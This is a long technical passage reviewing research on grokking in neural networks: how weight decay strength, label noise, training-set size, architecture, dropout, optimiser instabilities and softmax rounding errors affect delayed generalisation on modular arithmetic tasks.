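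Verma calculated α at 11 points in the run that ended at 46%. It fell from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, as the network began to generalise, and stayed at about 1.5 or below until the end. In this run, α was below 2 through thousands of epochs of good test accuracy, so a value below 2 couldn't have warned of the collapse. This is evidence against α, but it comes from a single seed and doesn't test the correlation traps. The starting value also raises doubts about the measurement, because under Prakash and Martin's framework, random weights should give an α of about 5 or more.

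## Why training and test loss can fall together late

In some runs, training and test loss both stay high for a long time and then fall together, so a late, abrupt fall in test loss isn't always grokking. In a run that does grok, training loss can also drop slightly further when test loss falls. These patterns have three different causes.

| Cause | Before the fall | Fall in training loss | With weaker weight decay |
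|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful or fresh data | both losses high | large | losses still fall together |
| Switch to a more efficient solution | training loss low, test loss high | very small | same pattern, usually later |
| Decay too strong for memorising | both losses high | large | training loss falls first |

Only the switch to a more efficient solution is grokking in the strict sense. It is easy to recognise because training accuracy is already close to 100% before test loss falls. Plentiful data and very strong decay can produce the same training and test loss curves as each other, so distinguishing these two causes requires a second run with weaker decay.

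### Data that never repeat

Memorising an example lowers the loss only if the example comes up again. Nanda and colleagues removed that benefit by training a two-layer, attention-only transformer on new sequences at every step. In their repeated-subsequence task, the network reads random numbers and has to continue a stretch that occurs twice. Training and test loss coincided throughout, including during a sharp drop.

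Every training batch contained sequences the network hadn't seen before, so the training loss, like the test loss, measured performance on unseen data. The two curves would therefore have coincided whatever the network had learned, and their agreement isn't evidence about how it solved the task. The initial period in which both losses stayed high still needs an explanation.

A large fixed training set can have the same effect even though its examples repeat, as in modular addition when the model trains on 60% or more of the pairs.

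### Why a circuit starts slowly

The circuit that continues a repeated stretch of numbers consists of two attention heads. One records the previous number, and the other uses that record. Neither head lowers the loss on its own.

In the made-up circuit with output uv and target 1, the gradient on each weight is about 0.01 when both weights are 0.01. The gradient is about 0.35, or 35 times larger, when the output reaches one half. If both weights were exactly zero, there would be no gradient and the circuit would never form.

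AdamW partly makes up for weak gradients, since it moves a weight at nearly full speed when that weight's gradient keeps the same sign. With fresh data, however, the gradient also varies randomly from batch to batch. If this noise is much larger than the consistent part of the gradient, AdamW's normalised steps mostly cancel out and progress is slow.

Nanda and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for how a circuit gets started when its parts are useless alone, and present all of them as speculation. One is that the parts develop in sequence, as a light-sensitive membrane might have evolved before the lens of an eye. This can't fully explain the circuit here, because the first head is useless until the second exists.

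Another possibility is that the weights follow a random walk until two partly formed attention heads happen to work together, and gradient descent then completes the circuit. Beren Millidge had suggested a random walk as an explanation of grokking itself, in which a network drifts among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises.

According to the lottery-ticket explanation, a randomly initialised network already contains many rough pieces of circuits. Gradients on useless pieces average out to zero, while those on useful pieces keep pointing the same way, so training gradually strengthens the useful ones. For example, a head that attends equally to all earlier positions passes on a weak signal about the previous number, mixed with signals about all the others. A second head can learn to use this signal, and once it improves, training pushes the first head to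 attend more to the previous position.

A network is unlikely to reach a working pair of heads by a pure random walk, because such pairs occupy a very small part of the space of possible weights. In the standard modular addition run, measures of how well the network had learned the rule also improved steadily for thousands of epochs before test loss fell. A network that found the rule by chance would not show this gradual improvement. That run also used the full training set at every step, so it lacked the batch-to-batch noise that could drive a random walk.

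The evidence for the lottery-ticket explanation is weaker. Eric Michaud, who co-wrote *Omnigrok*, projected a network's untrained number embeddings onto the two main directions of its trained embeddings and found that the numbers already formed a rough circle. This suggests that training strengthened a pattern that was there by chance, but the result comes from modular addition, where the parts of the circuit are different. It is also hard to distinguish a useful piece that was present at the start from one that arose by chance in the first few hundred training steps. Nanda and colleagues favour the lottery-ticket explanation but suspect that all three contribute.

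### The small fall after grokking

A network that groks brings its training loss close to zero before it switches to the rule, but Nanda and colleagues observed that this loss ends up slightly lower after the switch.

In the toy model, a circuit stops growing when the error probability reaches λ/(2c). Replacing a memorising circuit with one four times as efficient therefore lowers the training loss from 0.010 to 0.0025.

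These numbers don't apply to AdamW, but the direction of the effect should, because a more efficient circuit gets a larger margin, and so a lower loss, from weights of the same size.

A fall of 0.0075 is visible only on a logarithmic axis when plotted alongside a test loss above 4. A late drop in training loss doesn't by itself indicate a switch to a better rule, since test loss rose during the drop near epoch 43,000.

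### When decay is too strong for memorising

If weight decay is strong enough, the network may never form a memorising circuit. Training loss then stays high until the network learns the underlying rule, when both losses fall together.

In the toy model, with c = 0.005 for memorising and c = 0.02 for the rule, this happens when λ is between about 0.0099 and 0.040.

To see how long the rule takes to grow, let a single weight w set the strength of each circuit, with N = w². Under gradient flow on the total cost,

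dw/dt = (2cq − λ)w

where q is again the remaining error probability. While w is small, q stays at almost exactly (P − 1)/P, so the weight grows exponentially at the rate

2c(P − 1)/P − λ

At λ = 0.012, this rate is about −0.002 for the memorising circuit, so the circuit's weight shrinks from the start. The rate for the rule is positive but gets close to zero as λ approaches 0.040. In the table, the rule's weight starts at 0.001 and P = 113.

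| | λ = 0.012 | λ = 0.036 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.0276 | 0.0036 |
| Time for w to grow from 0.001 to 1 | about 250 | about 1,900 |
| Time until the loss falls below 4.5 | about 290 | about 2,200 |
| Final loss | 0.36 | 2.30 |

At λ = 0.012 the loss stays above 4.5 for about 290 time units and then falls below 0.6 within about 70 more. Training and test loss are identical throughout, because the rule works equally well on seen and unseen inputs. Tripling λ makes the wait more than seven times as long, whereas in ordinary grokking stronger decay usually shortens the delay.

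Another clue is that the final loss at λ = 0.036 settles at 2.30 even though accuracy is perfect, because the network gives the right answer a probability of 10% and each wrong answer only about 0.8%. A network with plentiful data and moderate decay can become much more confident.

For a fixed training set, plentiful data and strong decay differ in degree. The toy model's memorising efficiency is c = 20/D for D examples, so at λ = 0.012 memorising is impossible above roughly 3,300 examples, although the memorising circuit could survive the same decay with 2,000. The modulus-401 runs look more like a case of plentiful data, because the network generalised without a delay at every λ from 8 down to 0.3. If strong decay had been suppressing memorisation, lowering λ to 0.3 would probably have brought back an early fall in training loss.

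The toy model doesn't explain why memorisation usually comes first, since with equal starting weights the rule grows faster than memorisation even under weak decay. The prediction also depends on both circuits' gradients shrinking with their weights. If the margin from memorising were proportional to w instead of w², the gradient would stay above zero at w = 0, and decay could weaken memorisation but never remove it.

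In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solve a model in which training and test loss fall together late in training. Each input has one weak feature of size ε that always determines the label, and d random features unrelated to it. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each random feature by a single weight. Training minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty.

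The random features let the model fit many of its n training labels almost at once. The useful feature's contribution, θ = εuv, starts small and follows an S-shaped curve. When d is a fixed fraction of n below 1, and both numbers are large, θ initially grows at the rate

2(ε(1 − d/n) − λ)

As in the toy calculation, stronger decay slows the rule down, and it eliminates the rule completely once λ exceeds ε(1 − d/n).

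In one of their settings, n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, which puts that limit at 0.001. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires a smaller λ, below about 0.00017 by their formula, because the random features still add noise to the model's answers even when it keeps the useful feature. If θ starts at 0.001, the predicted time is about 4,250 units without decay and about 5,200 at λ = 0.0001. The delay also grows with the logarithm of the initial 1/θ, just as the toy model's rule takes longer to grow from a smaller weight.

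In Gning and Dohmatob's model, training accuracy still rises early because weight decay doesn't remove the weights on the random features. Their result supports the claim that strong decay can slow the growth of a rule, but not that both losses then fall together. They also warn that similar learning curves can have different causes.

### Looking for it in trained networks

Experiments that raise λ haven't shown this pattern clearly. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) compares a low λ with λ = 2 and reports that the higher value narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and made the change sharper. But faster removal of a memorising circuit could also narrow the gap, and the delayed generalisation occurred at the low value, not the high one. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 stopped the network from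 memorising or generalising on any of the four tasks. If there was a range of λ in which only the rule could survive, that increase went past it.

Mislabelled training examples give a more direct test. A network can match a wrong label only by memorising it, because the rule gives the true answer. Accuracy on the wrong labels therefore measures memorisation separately from generalisation.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. They trained for 2,000 steps using squared error and AdamW with η = 0.01.

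| λ | Shrinkage per step | Wrong labels memorised | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nearly all | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | 5% | some | 70–90% | near 100% |
| 15 | 15% | almost none | about 65% | near 100% |

With λ = 15, the network did better on the test set than on the training set, because it gave the true answers to training examples with wrong labels. Strong weight decay had suppressed memorisation and left the rule intact, as the toy model predicts for the end of training.

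Doshi and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a single frequency, because the rule for modular addition uses wave-like weights. Without decay, the neurons formed two distinct groups. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the wrong labels fell but test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. At λ = 15, the less wave-like, memorising group had almost disappeared. This is good evidence that decay acts on separate memorising and generalising parts of this network.

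The order of events doesn't fit the toy model, however. Doshi and colleagues describe two stages in regularised training: the network first reaches high training and test accuracy, and then training accuracy suddenly drops from 100% to the share of training labels that are correct. Decay therefore undid memorisation after it had happened, whereas in the toy model the memorising circuit never grows. A network that gives up its wrong labels also fits its training data less well, so training loss should rise at this late stage rather than fall.

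The loss function matters too. With cross-entropy, which the standard run uses, the network ignored the wrong labels only in a narrow band of λ, and beyond that band it learned neither the labels nor the rule. Decay had the same general effect in a one-layer transformer and, on handwritten digits, in a four-layer network.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, ran a similar experiment with cross-entropy loss and modulus 113, mostly for 200,000 epochs. With stronger decay, networks had to be wider to fit every wrong label. But early in training, the networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, including a network that couldn't fit all the wrong labels by the end. Liu and Lu suggest this happens because each wrong label gets a larger gradient when training uses the whole dataset at every step. Here too, memorisation started early and decay restricted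 it later.

They also found that a network can contain the rule and still have poor test accuracy. With 80% of the training labels wrong, they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, and test accuracy became nearly perfect. High test loss therefore doesn't prove that the rule is missing, and the loss curves alone are a poor guide to when it formed.

In some tasks, networks learn a general rule before they memorise. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks trained with 20% wrong labels predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples by epoch 5. They began to memorise the wrong labels only around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked. A useful rule was easy to find in this task, so there was no long plateau, and test accuracy fell late in training.

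The kind of decay also affects what a network memorises. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a version that pushes each weight matrix towards fewer independent patterns. On handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, final test accuracy was almost 18 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, and the network memorised fewer wrong labels. A high λ is therefore not the only way to discourage memorising, and a penalty that suits the rule better might leave a wider range in which only the rule remains.

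None of these experiments shows both losses staying on a plateau because decay has prevented memorisation, so that remains a prediction of the toy model. AdamW may be part of the reason, because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. A small weight with a consistent gradient grows by about η per step almost regardless of λ, and decay matters only once the weight is larger. A memorising circuit can therefore start to form under decay that would have stopped it in the toy model.

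Plain gradient descent would give the prediction a fairer test. An experimenter could mislabel a few per cent of a fixed training set and raise the weight decay λ in small steps. If the prediction is right, then over some range of λ the network should never fit the wrong labels, and both losses should fall late, and later still as λ rises. Lowering λ below that range, with everything else unchanged, should bring back the early fall in training loss.

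## What happens with too little or too much weight decay

Weight decay can fail in two ways. If it is too weak, a network may memorise its training data and not generalise in the time allowed, and if it is too strong, the network may not learn the training data at all. Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, named these two failures and the two kinds of success that lie between them:

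- Comprehension: the network fits its training data and generalises promptly.
- Grokking: the network fits its training data early and generalises much later.
- Memorisation: the network fits its training data but doesn't generalise.
- Confusion: the network doesn't fit its training data.

Liu and colleagues required an accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps. They called a run comprehension if test accuracy got there less than 1,000 steps after training accuracy, and grokking if it took longer. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) use different criteria in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*:

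| Outcome | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Test accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | at least 95% | at least 95% | at least 50% |
| Grokking | at least 95% | at least 95% | below 50% |
| Memorisation | at least 95% | below 95% | any |
| Confusion | below 95% | below 95% | – |

The same run can get different labels under the two sets of criteria. Suppose training accuracy reaches 95% at step 300, when test accuracy is 10%, and test accuracy reaches 95% at step 900. Liu and colleagues would call this comprehension because the gap is shorter than 1,000 steps, but Tian and colleagues would call it grokking. If test accuracy is already 60% at step 300 but doesn't pass 90% until step 5,000, the labels are reversed.

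Tian and colleagues also classify networks by their accuracies at the end of training, so a network that generalises and later loses the rule, as some of Verma's did, counts as memorising. Their criteria don't cover a network that does well on the test set but not on the training set, which happened when Doshi and colleagues combined wrong training labels with strong weight decay.

### From too little decay to too much

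Manir and Rupa (2026) varied the weight decay λ over a wide range in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a four-layer network without attention on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, or about 1,880 examples. They used full-batch gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.03 and three seeds per setting, for up to 400,000 steps. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy.

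| λ | Seeds that grokked | Average delay in steps | Delay in decay times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 | 7.6 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (training data not fitted) | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 (training data not fitted) | – | – |

The last column accounts for the momentum setting of 0.9, which makes decay act about ten times as fast in the long run. The delay stays close to seven decay times, so it follows the inverse law well. At λ = 0.00001, seven decay times would be about 2.3 million steps, almost six times the length of the runs. Those networks count as memorising, but they may only have needed more time. The one seed that grokked at λ = 0.00005 would also have counted as memorising if Manir and Rupa had stopped at 350,000 steps.

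Grokking was fastest just below the weight decay at which training failed. Doubling λ from 0.001 to 0.002 stopped the network from reaching 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. The toy model has a similar cut-off. It also predicts that training and test loss will both fall late in training when decay is slightly too strong for memorising, but 60,000 steps may have been too few to see this.

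Verma mapped the same range with AdamW, using 210 runs of a small transformer trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. According to a curve fitted to the results, half of the networks grok at λ = 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.020). Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, roughly 90–100% of networks grokked, and the average time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At λ = 10 the network failed, and all its attention heads had identical patterns.

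An epoch in these runs is about ten steps, so 83 epochs is about 830 steps. A network that generalises that early can't have a gap of 1,000 steps, so Liu and colleagues would call it comprehension.

Verma's lower boundary also depends on how long training lasts. At λ = 0.0158 and η = 0.001, one decay time is about 63,000 steps, or 6,300 epochs. Verma estimates the boundary by calculating how much decay a network needs to generalise before training ends, and gets 0.0124. This is close to the measured value, but the calculation uses a constant fitted to a single run, and two of the five seeds Verma checked didn't fit.

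### The 12,000-parameter study

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found both kinds of failure in a much smaller network, a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights that had already been trained briefly on English text. Ootani trained the network on addition modulo 10 with 80 of the 100 possible pairs, using AdamW with η = 0.003 and batches of 16 examples. The last column of the table shows how much a weight with no gradient would shrink over 7,500 steps, about the length of the longest runs.

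| λ | Reported grokking rate | Average best test accuracy | Shrinkage over 7,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% | none |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | nearly 100% |

Ootani reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten seeds can't give a rate of 27%, or the 17% reported at the same λ for a stricter threshold. Both rates would fit 30 seeds, with 8 and 5 successes. The 27% may instead come from a separate experiment at λ = 0.01, where 81 of 300 runs succeeded, which is exactly 27%. It isn't clear from the paper which explanation is right.

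The mismatch doesn't change the overall pattern, because Ootani's larger experiments give similar rates. At λ = 0.01, 74 of 300 networks succeeded with one processor thread and 81 of 300 with four. At λ = 0.1, 86 of 100 succeeded.

The runs with λ = 0.01 did little better than those with no decay because they ended after about a fifth of a decay time, too soon for such weak decay to have much effect (see the shrinkage column). With longer training, the best λ in this table might be lower.

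At λ = 1, the average best test accuracy is 2%, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. This may be because the networks always give the most common answer in the training set. Each answer appears ten times in the full table, so that answer is the least common one in the test set.

Ootani counts a network as having grokked if its best test accuracy reaches 70%, even if test accuracy doesn't lag behind training accuracy. In the training curves for λ = 0.1, training and test loss both stay near the level of guessing for a few hundred epochs and then fall almost together. Training accuracy leads test accuracy by "at most a few tenths". These runs are closer to comprehension than to grokking. Their best test accuracy averages 82%, so some of them wouldn't meet the 95% criterion that Tian and colleagues set for both comprehension and grokking.

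The study also shows that a single run near a boundary is weak evidence. Changing the number of processor threads reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, even though this only alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. The overall success rate hardly changed.

### How the map moves as data grow

Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate as well as λ and mapped the outcomes. On small addition and permutation tasks, a high learning rate led to memorisation when weight decay was weak and to confusion when it was strong. Grokking lay between memorisation and comprehension on the map, which they took as a sign that it comes from badly tuned settings.

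In these maps, the learning rate and weight decay were varied only for the decoder, the part of the network that turns the combined inputs into an answer. The representations of the numbers had a fixed learning rate and no decay. The maps therefore aren't directly comparable with the standard run, where decay acts on every weight.

Tian and colleagues drew similar maps for training sets of increasing size. Their network had to compute the remainder when x to the power y is divided by 1997. They limited x and y to numbers below n, trained on half of the possible pairs, and raised n from 97 to 1997 in steps. Each map covers up to 121 combinations of learning rate and λ.

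As n grew, memorisation became rarer and eventually disappeared, comprehension appeared and spread, and confusion became common. None of these maps shows grokking. When Tian and colleagues divided by 997 instead of 1997, grokking appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597, but not at 97 or 797. This matches the middle range of training-set sizes in Nanda and colleagues' sweeps.

The exact boundaries are uncertain for two reasons. Each combination was run only once, and Ootani's results show that a run near a boundary can easily end up on the other side of it. Training also became shorter as the data grew, from 150,000 updates at n = 97 to about 62,000 at n = 1997, so some of the confusion at large n may come from stopping too early.

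More decay doesn't always make up for missing data. Ootani trained the 12,000-parameter network on ab + cd modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. With 160 examples, none of ten networks generalised at either λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.1. With 2,000 examples, four of ten generalised, and with 3,000 all ten did.

### Low-loss regions and their alignment

Tian and colleagues explain their maps using low-loss regions. A low-loss region is the set of all weight settings whose loss on a given dataset is below a chosen threshold. The training set and the test set each have one. A network that has memorised is inside only the training region, while one that has generalised is inside both.

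On this account, grokking happens only if the regions are misaligned, so that test loss is high in part of the training region, and the network enters that part before it reaches the overlap. The architecture and the data determine the regions, while λ, the learning rate and the starting weights determine the network's path. If the regions are well aligned, no choice of λ can produce grokking, and the only possible outcomes are comprehension and confusion.

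More data should make the regions smaller, since each example adds a condition the weights must meet. The overlap can't vanish as long as some network can learn the whole task, so the part outside it should shrink more. Tian and colleagues argue that the maps show this. They suggest that for division by 1997, the regions became aligned before there were enough training data to learn the task, so grokking couldn't occur.

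The logic is sound, but part of it is true by definition. If every weight setting that fits the training data also fits the test data, a network can't fit the training data long before the test data. Varma and colleagues' theory also requires, as its first premise, that a memorising solution exists. Low-loss regions don't explain why a network would leave the memorising part of such a region. Explaining that still requires weight decay or some other pressure.

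The evidence that the regions become aligned is also indirect. Tian and colleagues tried to push networks towards both low training loss and high test loss. This was easy at n = 97, but at n = 1997 the networks did badly on both sets. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the regions are better aligned or that the task is too hard to train on. Their network has about 900,000 weights and trains on about two million examples at n = 1997, so it may be too small to memorise them.

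The results of changing the network's size fit either explanation. On addition modulo 97, a smaller network reached comprehension at more settings than the original, while a larger one, which has more ways to memorise the same data, rarely did.

Tian and colleagues' other main experiment changed only which examples were in the training set. They put (a, b) and (b, a), which have the same sum, either both in the training set or both in the test set. When they trained on half of the table this way, test accuracy stayed low for 150,000 epochs across ten seeds, although the network grokked when trained on a random half. They call this "anti-grokking", but these networks never generalised, so it differs from the late collapse that Prakash and Martin describe.

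A random half of the table contains about 75% of the pairs in at least one order, while the symmetric half contains only 50%. A random 30% of the table also contains about 50%, so the symmetric split behaves like a smaller training set. All these runs had λ = 0, so they don't show whether weight decay could have made the networks generalize.

### Depth, architecture and activation

Manir and Rupa also compared different kinds of network, and several apparent differences between them depended on λ. In their first comparison, at λ = 0.002 and η = 0.01, a two-layer network grokked on four of five seeds and a four-layer network on none. The four-layer network never reached 99% training accuracy, so it hadn't memorised, although they suggest that it was stuck in its memorising solution.

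A four-layer network did grok on all five seeds with its width doubled, η raised to 0.03 and λ lowered to 0.0005, so having four layers doesn't in itself prevent grokking. An eight-layer network grokked on three of five seeds at the original η and λ. It was wider and had layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

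The comparison between transformers and networks without attention is harder to interpret because the optimiser, learning rate and λ all differ, although Manir and Rupa call the settings matched. The transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps with AdamW at λ = 1. This was only 1.11 times as long as the other network's average of 45,600 steps with momentum at λ = 0.0005.

They then compared each network at the λ that had looked best in a sweep with three seeds, and found the transformer 1.90 times slower, which they consider the definitive figure. But with five seeds, the transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. The whole change in the ratio comes from the other network, whose delay fell to 26,800 steps when λ rose from 0.0005 to 0.001. The transformer's delays also varied widely between seeds, so the results don't establish a reliable difference.

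The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, had a clearer effect, but the direction of that effect depended on the settings. The table compares ReLU, GELU (a smoother version of ReLU) and tanh, which maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. All the networks had four layers.

| Activation | λ = 0.002, η = 0.01, width 256 | λ = 0.0005, η = 0.03, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
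| GELU | 0 of 5 grokked | 5 of 5, average delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, average delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, average delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, average delay 242,700 | 2 of 5, average delay 188,000 |

GELU was the worst activation function in the first setting and the best in the second. Manir and Rupa attribute this to the strength of the decay, which stopped the GELU network from memorising in the first setting. That is plausible, although η and the width also differed between the settings. On multiplication modulo 97 with λ = 0.001, the GELU network also grokked almost four times as fast as the ReLU network.

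In another comparison, they report that a GELU network grokked 6.9 times as fast as a ReLU network, even though both did so at nearly the same weight norm. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay. In single runs with λ = 0.0005 for both, GELU took 54,000 steps and ReLU took 180,000, a factor of 3.3.

### Why no value of λ is right in general

The next table lists, for several experiments, the strongest decay that worked and the weakest that failed. The percentages show how much decay shrinks a weight per step, again allowing for momentum in the fourth row.

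| Network | Optimiser and η | Generalised at | Failed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma's small transformer | AdamW, 0.001 | λ = 2 (0.2%) | λ = 10 (1%) |
| Manir and Rupa's transformer | AdamW, 0.001 | λ = 5 (0.5%) | no failure up to λ = 5 |
| Ootani's transformer | AdamW, 0.003 | λ = 0.1 (0.03%) | λ = 1 (0.3%) |
| Manir and Rupa's network without attention | momentum, 0.03 | λ = 0.001 (0.03%) | λ = 0.002 (0.06%) |
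| Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention | AdamW, 0.01 | λ = 0.1 (0.1%) | λ = 0.3 (0.3%) |
| Doshi and colleagues' network, squared error | AdamW, 0.01 | λ = 15 (15%) | no failure up to λ = 15 |

The optimiser has the largest effect on which λ works. Verma trained a four-layer network without attention, 512 units wide, on addition modulo 97 with AdamW. It never grokked below λ = 0.05 and always did at 0.07. Manir and Rupa's network had the same depth, width and task, but they trained it with momentum, and λ = 0.002 was already too strong. The two experiments also used different learning rates and amounts of data, but the λ that Verma's network needed was more than 20 times one that was too strong for Manir and Rupa's.

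Manir and Rupa point out that the best λ in their sweeps was 5,000 times higher for the transformer than for the other network. Most of that gap disappears if we compare how fast the weights shrink. Decay shrank the transformer's weights by about 0.5% per step and the other network's by about 0.03%, a factor of about 17.

Shrinkage per step has no universal limit either, since 0.3% was too much for two networks in the table and 0.5% was fine for another. The loss function matters. With squared error, Doshi and colleagues' network tolerated 15% per step, but with cross-entropy it ignored wrong labels only in a narrow range of λ. Network size also matters. At λ = 1, Verma's transformer with 0.82 million weights generalised reliably, but one with 85 million collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

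The lower end of the range depends on the task. For example, the standard network needed stronger decay at modulus 53 than at modulus 113 to grok in the same time. When Verma trained transformers on four operations at the same seven values of λ, the share that grokked ranged from 49% to 73% across operations.

These differences explain why λ = 1 produces grokking in the standard example but stops Ootani's network from learning. Both setups used AdamW and cross-entropy, but Ootani's learning rate was three times higher, so decay removed 0.3% of each weight per step instead of 0.1%. The faster decay can't be the only reason, because the standard network still grokked at modulus 53 when decay removed 0.5% per step.

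Batch size probably matters too. Gradients from Ootani's batches of 16 vary from step to step and partly cancel out, while the decay always pulls weights towards zero. If only a tenth of the normalised gradient is left after cancelling, a weight at λ = 1 can't grow much beyond 0.1. In the standard run, which uses full batches, the limit is roughly 1.

Ootani's network is also 16 units wide, compared with 128 in the standard run, so fewer weights can add up to a confident answer. No experiment has separated the effects of these three differences.

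## Whether grokking needs weight decay

Experiments without weight decay give conflicting results. None of Xu's multi-task networks generalised at λ = 0, but about a fifth of Ootani's small networks did, and so did the network in the division run that made grokking famous. After a network has fitted its training data, its weights must keep changing for it to reach the generalising solution. Weight decay changes them at every step. At λ = 0 something else has to change them, and this happens in only some of the experiments.

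### The standard run without decay

When Nanda and colleagues set λ = 0 in the standard run, they saw neither grokking nor any sign of the rotation rule. They show one seed, which they describe as typical.

They then replaced weight decay with dropout on the hidden units. At each training step, dropout turned off each unit with probability p and multiplied the remaining units' outputs by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The network grokked on all three seeds with both p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, but apparently not with p = 0.8.

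Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with weight decay and with dropout, but never with an ℓ1 penalty. They speculate that dropout works because, like weight decay and unlike ℓ1, it encourages a network to spread its computation over many neurons. The contrast with ℓ1 doesn't hold for every network, since a small network trained by Notsawo and colleagues did grok with an ℓ1 penalty.

Dropout also led to a somewhat different solution, in which the embeddings of the input numbers were spread over many frequencies, whereas weight decay concentrates them on a few. With p = 0.2, test accuracy reached about 99.6%, but test loss stayed between 0.2 and 0.45. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

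The dropout runs weaken the case that grokking needs weight decay. In this set-up the network needed some form of regularisation, but weight decay was not the only one that worked.

### Instabilities in the optimiser

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on the division task without explicit regularisation. They used cross-entropy loss, Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 examples. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

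During the wait, the network went through repeated slingshots. In each one, the norm of its last layer grew quickly while its internal features barely changed. Then the training loss spiked, the features changed rapidly and the norm levelled off. Jumps in test accuracy usually came at these moments. Without explicit regularisation, Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost only when slingshots occurred. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide updates by a running average of recent gradient sizes, but not with plain gradient descent or gradient descent with momentum.

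To test the connection, they varied Adam's small constant ε. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network still hadn't generalised after 500,000 steps.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because ε also affects the size of ordinary steps. For a steady gradient g, Adam's normalised step is roughly |g|/(|g| + ε). With a gradient of 10⁻⁸, the step is half its full size at ε = 10⁻⁸, but only about a thousandth at ε = 10⁻⁵. The large ε could therefore have prevented grokking by nearly stopping the network's training after memorisation, whether or not slingshots matter.

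Nanda and colleagues found that their regularised networks often grokked without slingshots. They speculate that without weight decay, slingshots act as implicit regularisation that favours the simpler solution. Thilak and colleagues suspect that slingshots begin where the loss surface curves too sharply for Adam to stay stable. Later work traces them to the way computers round numbers.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

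The softmax is the calculation that turns logits into probabilities. Let m be the margin between the right answer's logit and the wrong answers' logits taken together, so that the right answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right answer's logit is

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

The gradient for the right answer is never zero in exact arithmetic. But most networks train with 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds a number just above 1 down to 1 if the difference is less than about 0.00000006. At m = 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004, so the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to 1, and the loss and this gradient both become zero. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the computer calculates them without adding them to 1.

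Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this "softmax collapse" and argue that it is why many networks fail to grok without regularisation. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 at λ = 0. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when softmax collapse set in. It rose for longer when they calculated the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which postpone the collapse until the margin reaches about 36.7. With less data the collapse came earlier, and with 40% of the pairs it came before test accuracy had improved. In another run, a network that had been generalising stopped improving when they removed the right answers' gradients at epoch 6,000.

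The margins grow so large because scaling up the logits keeps lowering the loss after memorisation. In a three-layer network without bias terms, for example, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the logits by 1.33 and leaves every prediction the same. A margin of 10 over a single wrong answer becomes 13.3, and the loss falls from about 0.000045 to 0.0000017. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, especially in the output layer.

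They tried two main remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which is x + 1 when x is positive or zero and 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. With StableMax and no weight decay, the same kind of network grokked on three tasks, including modular addition with 40% of the pairs. The network's weight norm rose substantially throughout training.

The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights:

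g⊥ = g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w

With ⊥Grad, the optimiser can change the direction of the weight vector but can't simply scale it up. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. On modular addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than the best weight decay setting that Prieto and colleagues tried.

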